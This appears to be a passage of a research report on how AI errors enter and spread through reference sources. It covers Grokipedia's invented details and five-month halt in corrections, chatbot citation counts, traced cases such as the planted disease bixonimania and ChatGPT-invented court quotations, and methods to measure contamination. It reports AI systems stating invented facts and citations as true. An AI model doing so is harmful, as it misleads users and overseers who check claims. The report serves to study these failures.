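People who read articles about themselves can check facts that no database covers. In *Elon Musk's Grokipedia is littered with mistakes* (2026), Adair, the founder of the fact-checking site PolitiFact, describes finding 32 errors in Grokipedia's 5,600-word article about him, which was labelled as fact-checked by Grok. Seven of the errors were details that Grok seemed to have invented. A second article merged Adair with a baseball player of the same name. Wikipedia's 700-word article on Adair had no errors.

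Some errors came from bad sources rather than invention. In *Source Wars and Bespoke Realities*, DiResta describes an entry that falsely claimed her research team had censored 22 million tweets. Grok had taken the claim from a political activist. Checking only that the source existed and supported the sentence would not have caught the error.

These are single articles, and people tend to publish more complaints about bad entries than praise for good ones. Human fact-checkers also make mistakes about Grokipedia. PolitiFact (2025) listed a Grokipedia statement about the Nobel Prize ceremony as an error, then issued a correction because Grokipedia had been right.

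### Five months without corrections

In its first months, Grokipedia typically decided on a suggested edit in about three minutes, much faster than Wikipedia's volunteers could. The suggestions included spam and political manipulation as well as real corrections, so these quick decisions weren't always good.

DiResta and Robertson (2026), in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn't Tell Anyone*, examined 34,519 Grokipedia articles and found no decisions on suggested edits after about 24 April 2026. More than 13,000 suggestions were waiting, including requests to add that SpaceX had gone public in June. To see whether Grok was still revising articles outside the review queue, they compared archived copies of about 480 pages from before and after that date and found no changes to the article text.

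Updates resumed in late September, according to Adair, and CHIP Online's *Aylarca sessiz kalan Grokipedia yeniden uyandı* (2026) reported that Grok was again checking articles and processing suggestions. In the stock model's terms, the correction rate for every article had been zero for about five months. Wikipedia loses editors and bots too, but no one person can switch off its corrections because they depend on thousands of people.

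Grokipedia's log of past edits also became unreliable. A mass rewrite in March 2026 seems to have broken the links between suggestions and the passages they referred to. The site then relabelled many accepted edits as rejected, even though several of those corrections were still in the articles. Anyone who used the log to measure how long errors last on the site would get the wrong answer.

### The case for an AI encyclopedia

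Adair also credits Grok with finding accurate details on obscure websites and adding context that Wikipedia lacked, and thinks Wikipedia's overworked editors could use AI in the same way. In *Grokipedia’s Politicized Hallucinations (About Me)*, Savage (2026), a New York Times reporter, accuses the entry of disinformation with a conservative slant, but found the basic biography accurate, down to the level of honours on an undergraduate degree. DiResta and Robertson say that many articles are thorough and well organised, and that an AI encyclopedia with people involved could cover more than Wikipedia does.

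A correct AI-written article on a neglected subject could fill a data void, and the overseer would be better off than with no source. Saeed and Razniewski's encyclopedia, for which GPT-5-mini wrote roughly a million articles, illustrates the potential and the risk. About 43% of the subjects their models chose had no Wikipedia article. For subjects that Wikipedia covers, 68.4% of the claims had support there. For subjects that it doesn't cover but for which the team found usable evidence elsewhere, 57.6% of the claims had support.

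Most of the shortfall came from claims that nobody could confirm or refute. On subjects that Wikipedia covers, these made up 30.5% of the claims, while only 1.2% conflicted with the evidence. Grokipedia appears to search for sources instead of writing from memory, so its articles may do better. But an AI encyclopedia adds the most to the record on subjects that few other sources cover, which leaves little to check its articles against.

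Grokipedia may also have helped Wikipedia indirectly. Research by Leung and Strumpf on 1.4 million biographies, cited by Mehdizadeh and colleagues, found that Wikipedia pages with a Grokipedia counterpart later received more visits and more human edits. Editing increased more where the two articles differed more.

### How often chatbots cite it

The available counts come mainly from companies that sell search marketing tools and advice, which benefit if clients worry about where chatbots get their information. techyes' *Ai chatbots citing grokipedia*, a repost of a report by The Verge, gives counts from two companies, Ahrefs and Profound. Ahrefs ran 13.6 million prompts and found that ChatGPT cited Grokipedia in more than 263,000 answers, or just under 2%, and English Wikipedia in 2.9 million, or 21%. Profound put Grokipedia's share of ChatGPT's citations at 0.01% to 0.02%.

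The figures differ partly because one company counted answers and the other counted citations. If every answer had ten citations and 2% of answers cited Grokipedia once, Grokipedia's share of citations would be 0.2%. That is still at least ten times Profound's figure, so the two companies probably used very different prompts.

By March 2026, Ahrefs had counted about 356,000 citations of Grokipedia and about 25 million of Wikipedia across several AI systems. On these numbers, these systems clearly favour the human-edited encyclopedia. In Ahrefs' analysis, *Wikipedia vs Grokipedia*, Law nevertheless calls Grokipedia's influence on AI answers strong for its size.

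An average over all questions also doesn't show which kinds of question draw the citations. According to a copy of Wikipedia's article on Grokipedia hosted by backiee, The Verge reported in January 2026 that chatbots from Google, Microsoft and Perplexity were using Grokipedia for niche or highly specific questions. A source with a tiny share of all citations could have a much larger share of those an overseer needs when checking an obscure claim.

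The counts also changed quickly. Search Engine Roundtable's *Grokipedia Seeing Decline In Google Search Visibility* (2026) reported in February that the site's visibility was falling in both Google and ChatGPT after a surge in January. Stan Ventures (2026), a search marketing agency, found that by April Grokipedia ranked in Google's top three for 7,103 searches, down from a peak of 25,172. The agency argues that chatbots' citations tend to follow Google's rankings, but it has a commercial interest in that conclusion because it sells help with those rankings.

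If the agency is right, chatbots rely partly on search engines to assess a source's reputation. This gives the manageability view some support, since a search company can sharply reduce a weak source's exposure without anyone deleting a page. It also means that many AI systems may use the same bad source when a search engine ranks it too highly, as seems to have happened in January.

AI text is less common on the web's best-linked sites, so systems that prefer those sites should cite less of it. Links to Grokipedia are easy to count because its text can be identified as AI-written from the web address. Most AI text has no such label, so this count can't show how many of the other pages cited in an answer were AI-written. To estimate that share, researchers would have to run the cited pages through a detector and correct for its errors. A detector company's own estimate would be a useful lead,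 but the company benefits from a high number.

### From chosen questions to everyday use

An audit shows how the chatbots it tested answered a set of questions on a particular date. The second Pravda audit took place on a single day, 22 April 2025. An audit of Grokipedia citations would have given different results in January 2026 than in April 2026.

The number of answers in an audit also doesn't measure how many separate cases it observed. Alyukov and colleagues' 34 Pravda links came from just five combinations of a chatbot and a question, each repeated up to eight times. The repetition shows that Copilot's behaviour was consistent, but not how it would answer other questions. The audit used 13 different questions, so replacing two or three could have changed the result considerably.

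How often chatbots link to Pravda depends mostly on the mix of questions they are asked. In that audit, about 10.6% of answers to the narrower questions linked to Pravda, and none of the answers to broad ones did. If 1% of the questions people ask chatbots about the war were as narrow as these, roughly one answer in 1,000 would link to the network. For a fact-checker who only looks up such obscure claims, it would be about one in ten. The rate for ordinary users therefore can't be used as the rate for overseers, even when the chatbots are the same.

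AI companies could work out the real mix of questions from their records, and Alyukov and colleagues call on them to publish it in aggregated form. An organisation that uses AI to check claims could work out the mix of its own searches, and those records would be more useful for oversight.

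## Documented cases of false claims that travelled between sources

Audits show that chatbots sometimes cite bad sources, but they don't show where a false claim started or where it spread next. Finding that out requires following a single claim from page to page and dating each step. Journalists, scientists and lawyers have done this for a handful of claims, and have shown that errors can pass from published sources into AI systems and vice versa. However, only one of the main cases is confirmed to have begun with a chatbot's mistake.

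### A joke that lasted six years on Wikipedia

Full loops existed long before chatbots. In July 2008, Dylan Breves, a 17-year-old student from New York, edited Wikipedia's article on the coati to say the animal was also known as "a Brazilian aardvark". Breves and his brother had seen coatis at Iguaçu Falls in Brazil and mistaken them for aardvarks, which live in Africa. He gave no source because he had made the name up. About a year later he searched for the name and found hundreds of websites about coatis, according to the New Yorker article that Walsh (2014) quotes in *The Invention Of The Brazilian Aardvark*.

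On the same day in June 2010, The Independent, the Daily Express, The Daily Telegraph and Metro all used the name in stories about exotic animals living wild in Britain. They probably worked from the same report, which would make them one source rather than four. A Wikipedia editor then cited a newspaper article as evidence for the nickname, although the nickname had come from Wikipedia. Books from two university presses also repeated it. The New Yorker told Breves's story in May 2014, and Wikipedia editors removed the name.

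For most of those six years, an overseer who looked up the nickname would have found Wikipedia and several newspapers in agreement. The only sign of a problem was that nobody had used the phrase online before July 2008. Unlike most claims, a claim about a nickname becomes true if enough people repeat it, and by 2014 some people did call the coati a Brazilian aardvark.

A false claim can become hard to remove once it has been repeated. In 2009, someone wrote on Wikipedia that Casio had released its F-91W watch in 1991, and the BBC repeated this in 2011. Primary sources confirmed several times that the year was 1989, but the wrong year stayed on Wikipedia because the BBC is usually reliable. Editors restored the correct year only after a local American television station covered the error in 2019, which gave them a source to cite. The manageability view relies on source reputation to keep errors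 out, but the BBC's reputation preserved this one for about eight years.

Deleting an error doesn't always get rid of it. In 2007 a Wikipedia editor wrote that people in northern Canada call a group of rabbits a "fluffle". The claim disappeared from the article in 2010 but was back in 2015, this time citing a source from 2011. If that source took the word from Wikipedia, directly or indirectly, the article was citing a copy of its own deleted claim.

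### A disease invented to test chatbots

Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, wanted to show students how information gets into language models. She invented bixonimania, a condition in which blue light from screens supposedly causes sore eyes and darkened eyelids, and then left traces of it online.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 16 March 2024 | The first blog post about bixonimania appears on Medium |
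| April 2024 | Copilot, Gemini and ChatGPT repeat the claim |
| 26 April and 6 May 2024 | Two fake papers appear on a preprint server |
| 27 November 2024 | The journal *Cureus* publishes a paper that cites one of them |
| 30 March 2026 | *Cureus* retracts that paper after questions from Nature |
| 7 April 2026 | Nature publishes the story |

Copilot called the invented disease bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Gemini attributed it to too much blue light, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*. Training a new model usually takes months, so chatbots that repeated the claim within weeks probably found it by searching the web. Any answer from before 26 April must have relied on the blog posts, because the preprints weren't out yet. Osmanovic Thunström had designed the test around training data from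 Common Crawl, but the early results look more like a failure of retrieval.

The papers were obviously fake. The lead author's name translates roughly as "lying loser", the funders included the Galactic Triad, and the text included the sentence "This entire paper is made up." Osmanovic Thunström told Feltman, in *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, that she had expected some kind of filter to stop the preprints and was surprised that none did.

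She also reported that when she gave a chatbot only the symptoms, it first suggested ordinary explanations such as conjunctivitis and allergies. It suggested bixonimania only after she had ruled those out and mentioned long hours at a screen. The average patient with sore eyes was therefore unlikely to hear of the disease. An overseer checking whether bixonimania exists is in a worse position, because searching for the name leads straight to the data void.

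The claim then appeared in a journal paper, *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2024), which studied 250 patients with dark circles around their eyes and described bixonimania as an emerging condition of this kind. Osmanovic Thunström says chatbots treated the disease more seriously once a peer-reviewed paper mentioned it, though she gave Feltman no before-and-after figures.

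Nobody has established how the authors found the preprint, so the evidence is incomplete for what people often describe as an AI error loop. AI Central reports that Osmanovic Thunström suspects researchers used AI tools to compile their references without checking them. If a chatbot suggested the preprint to the authors, the claim went from the web to an AI system and back into the literature. If they found it with an ordinary search, they cited something unread, as researchers did before AI.

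Between November 2024 and March 2026, checking the claim against the literature could easily have failed to expose it as false. A search would have found two preprints and a peer-reviewed paper that supported the claim, and probably nothing that disputed it. Anyone who read the methods section of a preprint would have seen that it was a joke. But a program that reads only a short snippet of each result might never have reached that section, and the journal's reviewers evidently didn't read it.

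No safeguard at the preprint server, the journal or the AI companies stopped the claim before Nature started asking questions. OpenAI replied that newer models do better, but ChatGPT still gave mixed answers about the disease in March 2026. After Nature's article came out, several chatbots began answering correctly. By then, a search for the name could also find a news story calling the disease fake.

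The publicity led to another false claim. In May 2026, a viral thread said that ChatGPT had diagnosed 40 million people with bixonimania. AI Central traced the number to OpenAI's estimate of how many health questions of all kinds ChatGPT gets in a day.

A person planted this claim and tried to make it look credible to machines, so the case shows one way an AI error could spread, but not how often that happens. An accidental error might spread less, because nobody would plant it in several places at once, or more, because it would lack obvious signs of fabrication such as the starship mentioned in the acknowledgements.

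### A nonsense phrase with two possible origins

"Vegetative electron microscopy" doesn't exist, but by April 2025 Google Scholar listed 22 papers that mentioned it. Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri (2025), in *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, traced the phrase to two separate accidents.

A scanning error produced the nonsense phrase "vegetative electron microscopy". Software used to digitise two articles from the 1950s read across the columns and joined "vegetative" in one to "electron microscopy" in the next. Two Iranian papers used the phrase in English in 2017 and 2019, probably because of a mistranslation. Scanning electron microscopy is a standard technique, and the Farsi words for "scanning" and "vegetative" differ by a single dot.

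Snoswell and colleagues then tested whether language models had picked up the nonsense phrase by giving several models passages from the old articles and letting them continue the text. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, consistently produced the phrase, while the older GPT-2 and BERT did not. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 still produced it years later. The team thinks the models most likely got the phrase from Common Crawl.

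This is good evidence that a scanner's mistake got into the models, but weaker evidence that the models put the phrase into papers. A model that completes a garbled 1950s article with the garbled phrase may have memorised the article, and might never use the phrase when asked to describe a modern experiment. The 2017 and 2019 papers are also older than GPT-3. Retraction Watch (2025) reports that one publisher's correction changed the phrase to "scanning electron microscopy", which fits the mistranslation better than the scanning error. Later authors could have copied the phrase from earlier papers without using a chatbot. Some of the papers look like the work of paper mills, which sell authorship of fake research and reuse text.

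The phrase was in print for about five years before anyone publicly questioned it. In November 2022, a Russian chemist who uses a pseudonym noticed it in a new paper and commented on PubPeer, a site where scientists discuss published work. The journal retracted that paper in 2024. Another paper with the phrase came out in February 2024 in a journal owned by the publisher Elsevier.

When Retraction Watch asked about the paper, Elsevier replied that the journal's editor-in-chief had confirmed the phrase as a short way of saying "electron microscopy of vegetative structures", although the paper was about cellulose made by bacteria. Elsevier later issued a correction, but an overseer who had looked beyond the search results and asked a human authority would have got the wrong answer there too.

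### Invented precedents in two American courts

Courts provide clearer examples, because they date every document and lawyers can look up whether a cited case exists.

In October 2023 a woman in Georgia asked a court to reopen her divorce. Her husband's lawyer filed a response that cited seven cases, none of which seems to exist. The trial judge denied her request in an order that relied on two of the seven. The same lawyer appears to have drafted the order, so the false citations went from the response into a court ruling without anyone looking them up.

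The woman spotted the problem and appealed. The Court of Appeals of Georgia agreed on 18 July 2024 to hear her appeal (*Nimat Shahid v. Sufyan Esaam*, 2024). The husband's lawyer filed a brief that didn't respond to the point about fake cases. Of its 15 citations, seven were to cases that don't exist and four were to real cases unrelated to the argument. On 30 June 2025, Judge Watkins, writing for the appeals court, threw out the order and fined the lawyer $2,500, the most the law allows (*Shahid v. Esaam*, 2025).

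The appeals court had no transcript of the original hearing, and without one it normally presumes that the trial judge followed the law. It dropped that presumption because the woman had shown that the cases didn't exist. If she hadn't noticed, the order would probably have stood.

The AI origin of the fake cases is an inference, though. Watkins wrote that the filings looked like the work of generative AI, but made no finding about "who (or what)" had put the fake cases into the order.

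The origin of the errors in a New Jersey federal case has been confirmed. On 30 June 2025, Judge Julien Neals's court published an opinion that allowed shareholders to continue suing the drug company CorMedix. The opinion described three earlier cases as decided in shareholders' favour, but judges had dismissed all three. The ABA Journal's *Federal judge withdraws opinion after lawyer points out fake quotes* reports that the opinion also attributed invented quotations to earlier decisions and to the company's chief executive.

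Within about three weeks, shareholders suing a different company, Outlook Therapeutics, had cited the opinion as a reason not to dismiss their case. Today's General Counsel's *Judge Withdraws Opinion After Fabricated Quotes and Legal Errors Are Exposed* reports that Outlook's lawyers checked the opinion and told the court that it contained "pervasive and material inaccuracies". The shareholders then stopped relying on it.

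On 22 July CorMedix's lawyers wrote to Neals about the errors. In the letter, excerpted on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), they mentioned that the same problems had already come up in the Outlook case. Neals withdrew the opinion the next day and filed a corrected one on 19 August, according to Law360's *In re CorMedix Inc. Securities Litigation* (2025).

The lawyers' complaints didn't mention AI, and the judge's office declined to comment at first. After US senator Charles Grassley wrote to ask whether AI had played a part, Neals (2025) explained in a public reply dated 20 October that a law student intern had used ChatGPT for legal research, against the judge's rules, and that staff had published an early draft by mistake.

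This is the best-documented case of a chatbot's errors entering an authoritative source that other people then relied on. It is weak evidence of how well the court's normal checks work, because the draft skipped them. Neals says that every opinion usually goes through several rounds of review, with software that checks citations. According to a footnote in the letter, this software now also contains AI, though clerks have instructions to verify its work.

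For 23 days, an overseer who checked one of the invented quotations against a federal court opinion could have found it there. Looking up the older decision that the opinion claimed to quote would have exposed the invention in minutes. Most other reference sources can't be checked this way. For example, no original document lists every name people use for coatis.

### How fast, how visible, and who noticed

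| Claim | Source of the first error | How long it lasted | Who exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazilian aardvark | A student's joke | Almost 6 years | A magazine journalist |
| Bixonimania | A researcher's test | 2 years online, 16 months in a journal | The researcher and Nature |
| Vegetative electron microscopy | A scanner and probably a translation | 5 years before the first public doubt | A chemist reading a paper |
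| Georgia divorce order | Probably AI | At least 11 months | The opposing side |
| CorMedix opinion | ChatGPT | 23 days | Opposing lawyers in two lawsuits |

The fastest correction came where somebody stood to lose money if the error went uncorrected. Opposing lawyers have a reason to read every citation, and a judge has to deal with what they find. Most Wikipedia articles and scientific papers have no such opponent. Even in court, an error can persist after someone notices it. The woman in Georgia had pointed out the fake cases before July 2024, but the order remained in force for almost another year.

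Copying seems to have helped expose the CorMedix errors, because the Outlook shareholders put the opinion in front of a second set of hostile lawyers when they cited it. In terms of the stock model, the correction rate rose as the errors spread. With the watch and the rabbits, the rate fell because copies gave editors a reason to keep the error or restore it. The effect of copying seems to depend on whether new readers check the original or just count the sources that agree.

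The bixonimania and aardvark cases don't show whether AI has made false claims travel faster, though Jonathan Goodman and Mariam Rashid, Cambridge social scientists quoted in Smithsonian magazine, list speed among the things that are new. Bixonimania reached three chatbots within weeks, and Osmanovic Thunström was watching from the beginning. Breves found his aardvark joke on other websites after a year, but he hadn't looked before then, so it may have spread within weeks too.

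A clearer difference is that outsiders can't see what chatbots tell people. Breves could count the websites that had copied him, and anyone who knew better could write to them. A chatbot's answer appears on one person's screen, so nobody outside the AI companies can count how many people heard about bixonimania from a chatbot, and no outside expert could read those conversations and object. AI can also start a false claim without a prankster, by inventing a precedent for a user who only wanted help with research.

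False claims may, in one respect, be easier to correct in chatbots than in printed books. Several chatbots changed their answers about bixonimania soon after Nature's article, and each change reached many users at once, while existing printed books still mention Brazilian aardvarks.

### Why the cases can't give a rate

A case becomes known only if somebody notices that the claim is false, traces it, and publishes the result. Many error loops probably go undocumented because one of these steps never happens.

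The Wikipedia hoaxes that last longest are the ones most likely to be missing from any list of known hoaxes. In August 2020, editors discovered that *Mustelodon*, a supposedly extinct mammal with its own article, had never existed. The article had been up for 14 years and 9 months, which The Signpost (2020) called the longest of any documented hoax on the site. That same month, editors also found a hoax about a fictitious television show that had lasted 14 years and 5 months. A list made in July 2020 would have included neither of these two hoaxes, the oldest on record.

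A claim is easiest to trace when its wording is strange. A search for "Brazilian aardvark", "bixonimania" or "vegetative electron microscopy" finds the copies and little else. If a chatbot gave the wrong founding year for a town and a local website copied it, a search for that year would return millions of unrelated pages. Documented cases therefore mostly involve odd wording, although ordinary errors are the most likely to fool an overseer.

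Even when an error is traced, it may never be recorded as an AI error. The Georgia court made no finding about what had produced the fake cases, and in New Jersey the judge's own account came almost three months after the opinion was withdrawn.

The number of published cases reveals little about how many AI error loops exist. Suppose, hypothetically, that there are 1,000 loops. If people notice 20% of them, trace 20% of those to an origin, and confirm AI's role in 25% of the traced ones, there will be 10 published cases. If each percentage were half as large, it would take 8,000 loops to produce the same 10 cases. Nobody knows the real percentages, so 10 published cases could reflect either 1,000 loops or 8,000.

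Registers of AI incidents have the same limit. The OECD's entry on bixonimania, *AI Chatbots Spread False Medical Information After Experiment With Fabricated Disease* (2026), is dated 9 April 2026, two days after Nature's article and about two years after the chatbots first repeated the claim. A rise in registered incidents could mean that more errors are spreading or that more journalists are looking for them. The entry's summary is also labelled "AI generated".

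The missing cases don't all support the compounding view, because errors that somebody stopped early are just as invisible as errors that nobody caught. Osmanovic Thunström suspects that other authors cited the bixonimania papers and that reviewers made them remove the citation, but, as she told Feltman, "we cannot know if that's happened". Journals don't publish lists of the mistakes their reviewers removed. Nature would also have had much less to report if the chatbots had ignored her blog posts.

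## Measurements that would decide between the two views

Case reports can't show how often AI errors enter reference sources. To find out, researchers would need seven measurements, and methods for all of them already exist in fields such as ecology, software testing and the study of citations.

### Errors that a model and Wikipedia share

The false-agreement formula needs the correlation between the AI's errors and those of the reference source. In the nearest study, Gorbett and colleagues measured how errors correlate between pairs of AI models. To measure the correlation for Wikipedia, a team could start with facts that a primary record settles, such as founding dates in a company register or votes in a town council's minutes. Records that exist only on paper are best, because neither Wikipedia's editors nor the model is likely to have copied them. The team would compare each record with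 Wikipedia's text and with the model's answer from memory.

Suppose the team checks 2,000 facts and finds that the model gets 200 wrong and Wikipedia gets 60 wrong. If the errors were unrelated, roughly 6 facts would be wrong in both. If the same wrong answer appeared in both places 30 times, Wikipedia would confirm 15% of the model's errors instead of 3% at most.

Overlap alone wouldn't prove contamination, because models learn from Wikipedia, including its mistakes. To avoid this problem, the team could separately analyse errors that entered Wikipedia after the model's training data ended. If the model makes many of those errors too, some of them probably came from chatbots, which would favour the compounding view. An overlap close to chance would favour the manageability view.

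The work would be slow because Wikipedia is mostly right. Even 2,000 trips to the archive might turn up only 60 of its errors, and few of those would be recent. Some statistical methods estimate error rates without an answer key, using how often two checkers agree. But Gorbett and colleagues point out that these methods usually assume independent errors, so they fail when the checkers share mistakes.

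### How long AI errors last

To compare how long AI errors and human errors survive, researchers could borrow most of their method from Shi and colleagues' study of retracted papers on Wikipedia. Shi and colleagues measured time from a paper's retraction or its first citation on the page, whichever came later. They counted a correction only if it lasted, ignoring reversals of up to three revisions. For an AI error, researchers would measure from when the false sentence entered the page, but it is difficult to know which sentences came from AI.

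Korean Wikipedia has unusually good records of AI-assisted editing. Since May 2025, its editors have had a tool called WikiVault, which uses a language model mainly to translate articles from English, and the software tags every edit made with it. *When the Commons Appropriates a Large Language Model* (Song, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 55 editors used WikiVault in its first ten months, but it accounted for 11% of new articles and 27% of added text.

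Song's team also did much of the matching that a survival study needs. They matched 4,360 articles created with WikiVault to others from the same week and broad subject, and 1,767 older articles edited with WikiVault to others with similar page views, length and topics. Bilingual checkers could now read a random sample of the WikiVault articles and their matches, note every false statement, and trace each one through the page history.

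If AI errors disappeared within weeks, as fast as human errors on similar pages, that would strongly support the manageability view, while much longer lifetimes would support the compounding view. The actual times also matter, because AI errors that last no longer than human ones can still pile up if both last for years.

The existing results are ambiguous. In the week they were created, WikiVault articles were 13.6 percentage points more likely than their partners to lose some text. The gap shrank to 2 points a week later and stayed small. Other editors may have removed mistakes quickly, or the translators may have tidied their own drafts, with nobody checking them afterward. Song and colleagues didn't check whether the deleted text was false.

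Figures that show quick human corrections are also easy to misread. *Who Benefits from Wikipedia's Growth Mentorship?* (2026) dated reversals of newcomers' edits by searching page histories for later revisions that undid them. Among edits that another editor reversed within 48 hours, the median time to reversal was 105 minutes. That median excludes every edit that lasted longer than two days, so it isn't the typical lifetime of an error.

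The comparison group could also contain AI text that nobody tagged, which would make the two groups look more alike than they are. Nearly 80% of WikiVault's users had made more than 1,000 edits before they tried it, so their errors may be rarer and shorter-lived than beginners' errors.

### How many copies each error produces

Researchers can trace copying when an error is distinctive. Simkin and Roychowdhury, in *Stochastic modeling of citation slips*, studied misprints in references to twelve well-known physics papers. One paper had 4,301 citations, of which 196 had a wrong volume, page or year. Those 196 contained only 45 different misprints, and the most common appeared 78 times. A typical reference can go wrong in at least fifty likely ways, so independent errors would produce any one misprint about 4 times. Most of the 78 authors had presumably copied the misprint from someone else's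 reference list.

Invented references are even better markers, because different models rarely make up the same one. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* found one that credits a paper to an author named "The AI Guy". If a second article cited the same reference, its writer would almost certainly have taken it from the first article or from a source both articles used. A tracing study would have to keep these repeated references in its data. Zhao and colleagues' audit would be a poor starting point, because it can accept a title as real once several papers cite it.

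A team could collect several hundred distinctive errors, search for dated copies, and calculate how many new copies each uncorrected error produces per month. In the stock model, errors multiply if this copying rate is higher than the correction rate. For example, citations of retracted papers have a median life of 1,344 days, or about 44 months. If editors correct a constant share each month, that share is ln(2)/44, or about 1.6%. Errors with the same median life would multiply if each produced more than about 0.016 new copies a month.

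That is a low threshold, and a small study couldn't show whether the copying rate exceeds it. At exactly 0.016 copies per error per month, 100 errors would produce about 19 copies in a year, and chance could easily move that number up or down by eight. With 1,000 errors, about 190 copies would be expected, and chance would matter much less. A copying rate well below the correction rate, on obscure pages as well as popular ones, would support the manageability view, while a higher copying rate would support the compounding view.

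To find out whether errors are multiplying, researchers have to follow errors from a particular period until they disappear, or estimate the monthly rates. Dividing the number of copies by the total number of errors doesn't work. The total always includes the originals, so the ratio can never reach one, even when errors are multiplying fast, and many recent errors haven't had time to produce copies. In the physics example, the 196 misprints consisted of 45 originals and 151 copies, so the average misprint had produced 151/196 = 0.77 copies.

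They also have to decide what counts as a copy, since an article can repeat a false claim without endorsing it. Liu's main measure was whether the complete false claim appeared without an explicit rejection, which would also suit a tracing study.

The hardest part is telling whether an error passed from paper to paper or whether many papers copied it from one source. *GhostCite* (2026), an audit of computer science conferences, found the same wrong title for a paper on image recognition in 16 other papers. The error probably came from a "cite" button on the website OpenReview, which returned the wrong title. In the study's survey, 72.6% of researchers said they mostly took references from Google Scholar's cite button, compared with 4.8% who copied them from other papers. *The Case of the Mysterious Citations* (2026) warns that invented citations can enter such databases and reach authors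 through them.

Citation errors can therefore spread through database entries, so researchers need to know when each entry appeared. The database can also introduce errors. When Simkin and Roychowdhury looked up 88 supposed misprints in the original articles, 16 of the citations were correct and the database was wrong. *GhostCite* is the nearest modern study because it traced one clear path from paper to paper, but it doesn't estimate how many times a typical error is copied.

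### AI text in the pages overseers consult

Overseers' exposure to AI-written pages depends on what they look up, so the best data would be a log of real fact-checks that lists every page consulted. Researchers could run those pages through an AI-text detector, correct for its mistakes, and weight each page by how often overseers used it. They could then check a sample of the AI-written pages for errors.

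Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026), in *Synthetic Sources?*, came close to a measurement that would decide between the two views. They asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 712 questions from real users about politics, health and the environment, then ran Pangram's detector on 19,154 cited pages. The detector classified about 16% of the pages as AI-written, ranging from 7.3% for ChatGPT to 27.8% for Copilot.

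For comparison, Visokay and colleagues estimate that almost 24% of all web pages contain AI text. The audit's lower share could mean that the chatbots filter some of it out, or that Pangram failed to detect some of it. Pangram missed 31% of the articles in a test set from websites that journalists had identified as AI-written. If it missed the same proportion in the audit, the real share would be about 23%, nearly the same as the estimate for all web pages. This comparison is rough because the two studies used different detectors and covered different languages.

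Reputation made a difference among the most-cited websites. The top 25 received 24% of all citations but accounted for only 3% of the AI-written pages. The rest of the AI-written pages came from thousands of other sites, most of which the chatbots cited only once or twice.

If overseers' exposure to AI text were far below its share of the web, even for obscure claims, that would show that reputation protects them. If their exposure matched or exceeded that share, reputation would have failed to protect them. An audit of ordinary users' questions can't settle this.

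Citations also show only part of what a chatbot reads. *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results* (Strauss, Yang and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 14,000 logged answers and found that Perplexity's models typically visited ten relevant pages and cited no more than half of them. OpenAI's logs seemed incomplete, since they lacked 7% of the links in its models' answers.

### Errors that nobody has noticed

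Ecologists estimate how many fish live in a lake by catching some, marking them, releasing them, and counting the marked fish in a second catch. This method, called capture–recapture, also works for errors. Suppose two people independently review the same articles and find 60 and 50 errors, with 30 in common. The second reviewer found half of the errors the first found. If that reviewer also found half of the others, then 50 is half of the total, so there are 100 errors. Together the reviewers found 60 + 50 − 30 = 80, and both missed the other 20.

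The general formula for estimating the total number of errors is ab/c, where a and b are the numbers each reviewer found and c is the number both found. The mathematician George Pólya proposed it for proofreading in 1975. Klazar (2025) proves in *Cardinalities in proofreading* that it becomes proportionally more accurate as the number of errors grows, as long as the proofreaders are independent. Other researchers have used capture–recapture to estimate how many defects remain in software. *Quantifying underreporting of law-enforcement-related deaths in United States vital statistics* used it to estimate how many deaths were missing from both official records and a list based on news reports.

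Reviewers of AI text are rarely independent, because some errors are obvious to everyone and others fool nearly everyone. For example, a text might contain 50 obvious errors, each of which a reviewer has an 80% chance of spotting, and 50 subtle ones, each of which a reviewer has a 20% chance of spotting. Two reviewers would each find about 50 errors, 40 obvious and 10 subtle. They would have about 34 in common, 32 obvious and 2 subtle. Estimating the total from this overlap gives 50 × 50 / 34, or about 74 errors, instead of 100. The reviewers would think they had both missed 7 or 8 errors when they had missed 34.

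*Estimating prevalence of post-war health disorders using multiple systems data* describes the same problem with lists of patients, where people's unequal chances of appearing on a list make the lists overlap too much. The problem would be worse if both reviewers used related AI tools. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* recommends at least three lists, because researchers can't tell from two whether they depend on each other. For Wikipedia, the three lists could come from a subject expert, an editor who opens every cited source, and a program that compares articles with primary records.

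False alarms, by contrast, make the estimate too high. If 10 of the second reviewer's 50 errors were correct sentences, the estimate should have been 60 × 40 / 30 = 80 instead of 100. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026), a study of links in a computer-checked proof, compares this to misread DNA samples in ecology, which create "ghost" animals that nobody catches again. Someone therefore has to confirm every reported error before the calculation.

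Once false alarms are removed, the count of hidden errors is probably too low, so a high count would be strong evidence for the compounding view, while a low count would be only weak evidence for the manageability view. Wiki Education's staff have already checked 178 suspicious Wikipedia articles against their sources, so a second, independent review of those articles would be an easy place to start.

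### The old web against the new one

Another test is to check the same claims against web pages saved before 2022 and against today's web. A team would choose a few thousand claims about matters settled by then. Some would be true, and the rest would be actual mistakes made by AI models, since contaminated pages could appear to confirm those. A fact-checking program would judge every claim against each set of pages, and people would resolve any disagreements between the two verdicts.

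The most important result is the number of false claims that pass only with today's pages, minus the number that pass only with the old ones. If the difference is close to zero or negative, the web is no worse for checking claims than it was, and the manageability view is right so far. A clearly positive difference that grows every year would favour the compounding view. The team should also check a sample of the claims on which the program reached the same verdict with both sets of pages, because it could be wrong both times.

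*Same Agent, Different Answers* (Ning and Li, 2026) reports the closest experiment and shows how easily this comparison could mislead. An AI system answered 400 questions using a small collection of web pages, and again using a much larger collection that included the small one. Answers from the two collections differed in meaning 21.1% of the time. But answers also differed 10.9% of the time when the system answered twice from the same collection, so only about half of the difference was due to the pages.

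Accuracy, measured by exact matches with the answer key, fell by only 1.5 percentage points. Ning and Li varied the size of the collection, not its date. An archive comparison would therefore need collections of equal size and several runs per claim. Otherwise, researchers could mistake these effects for contamination.

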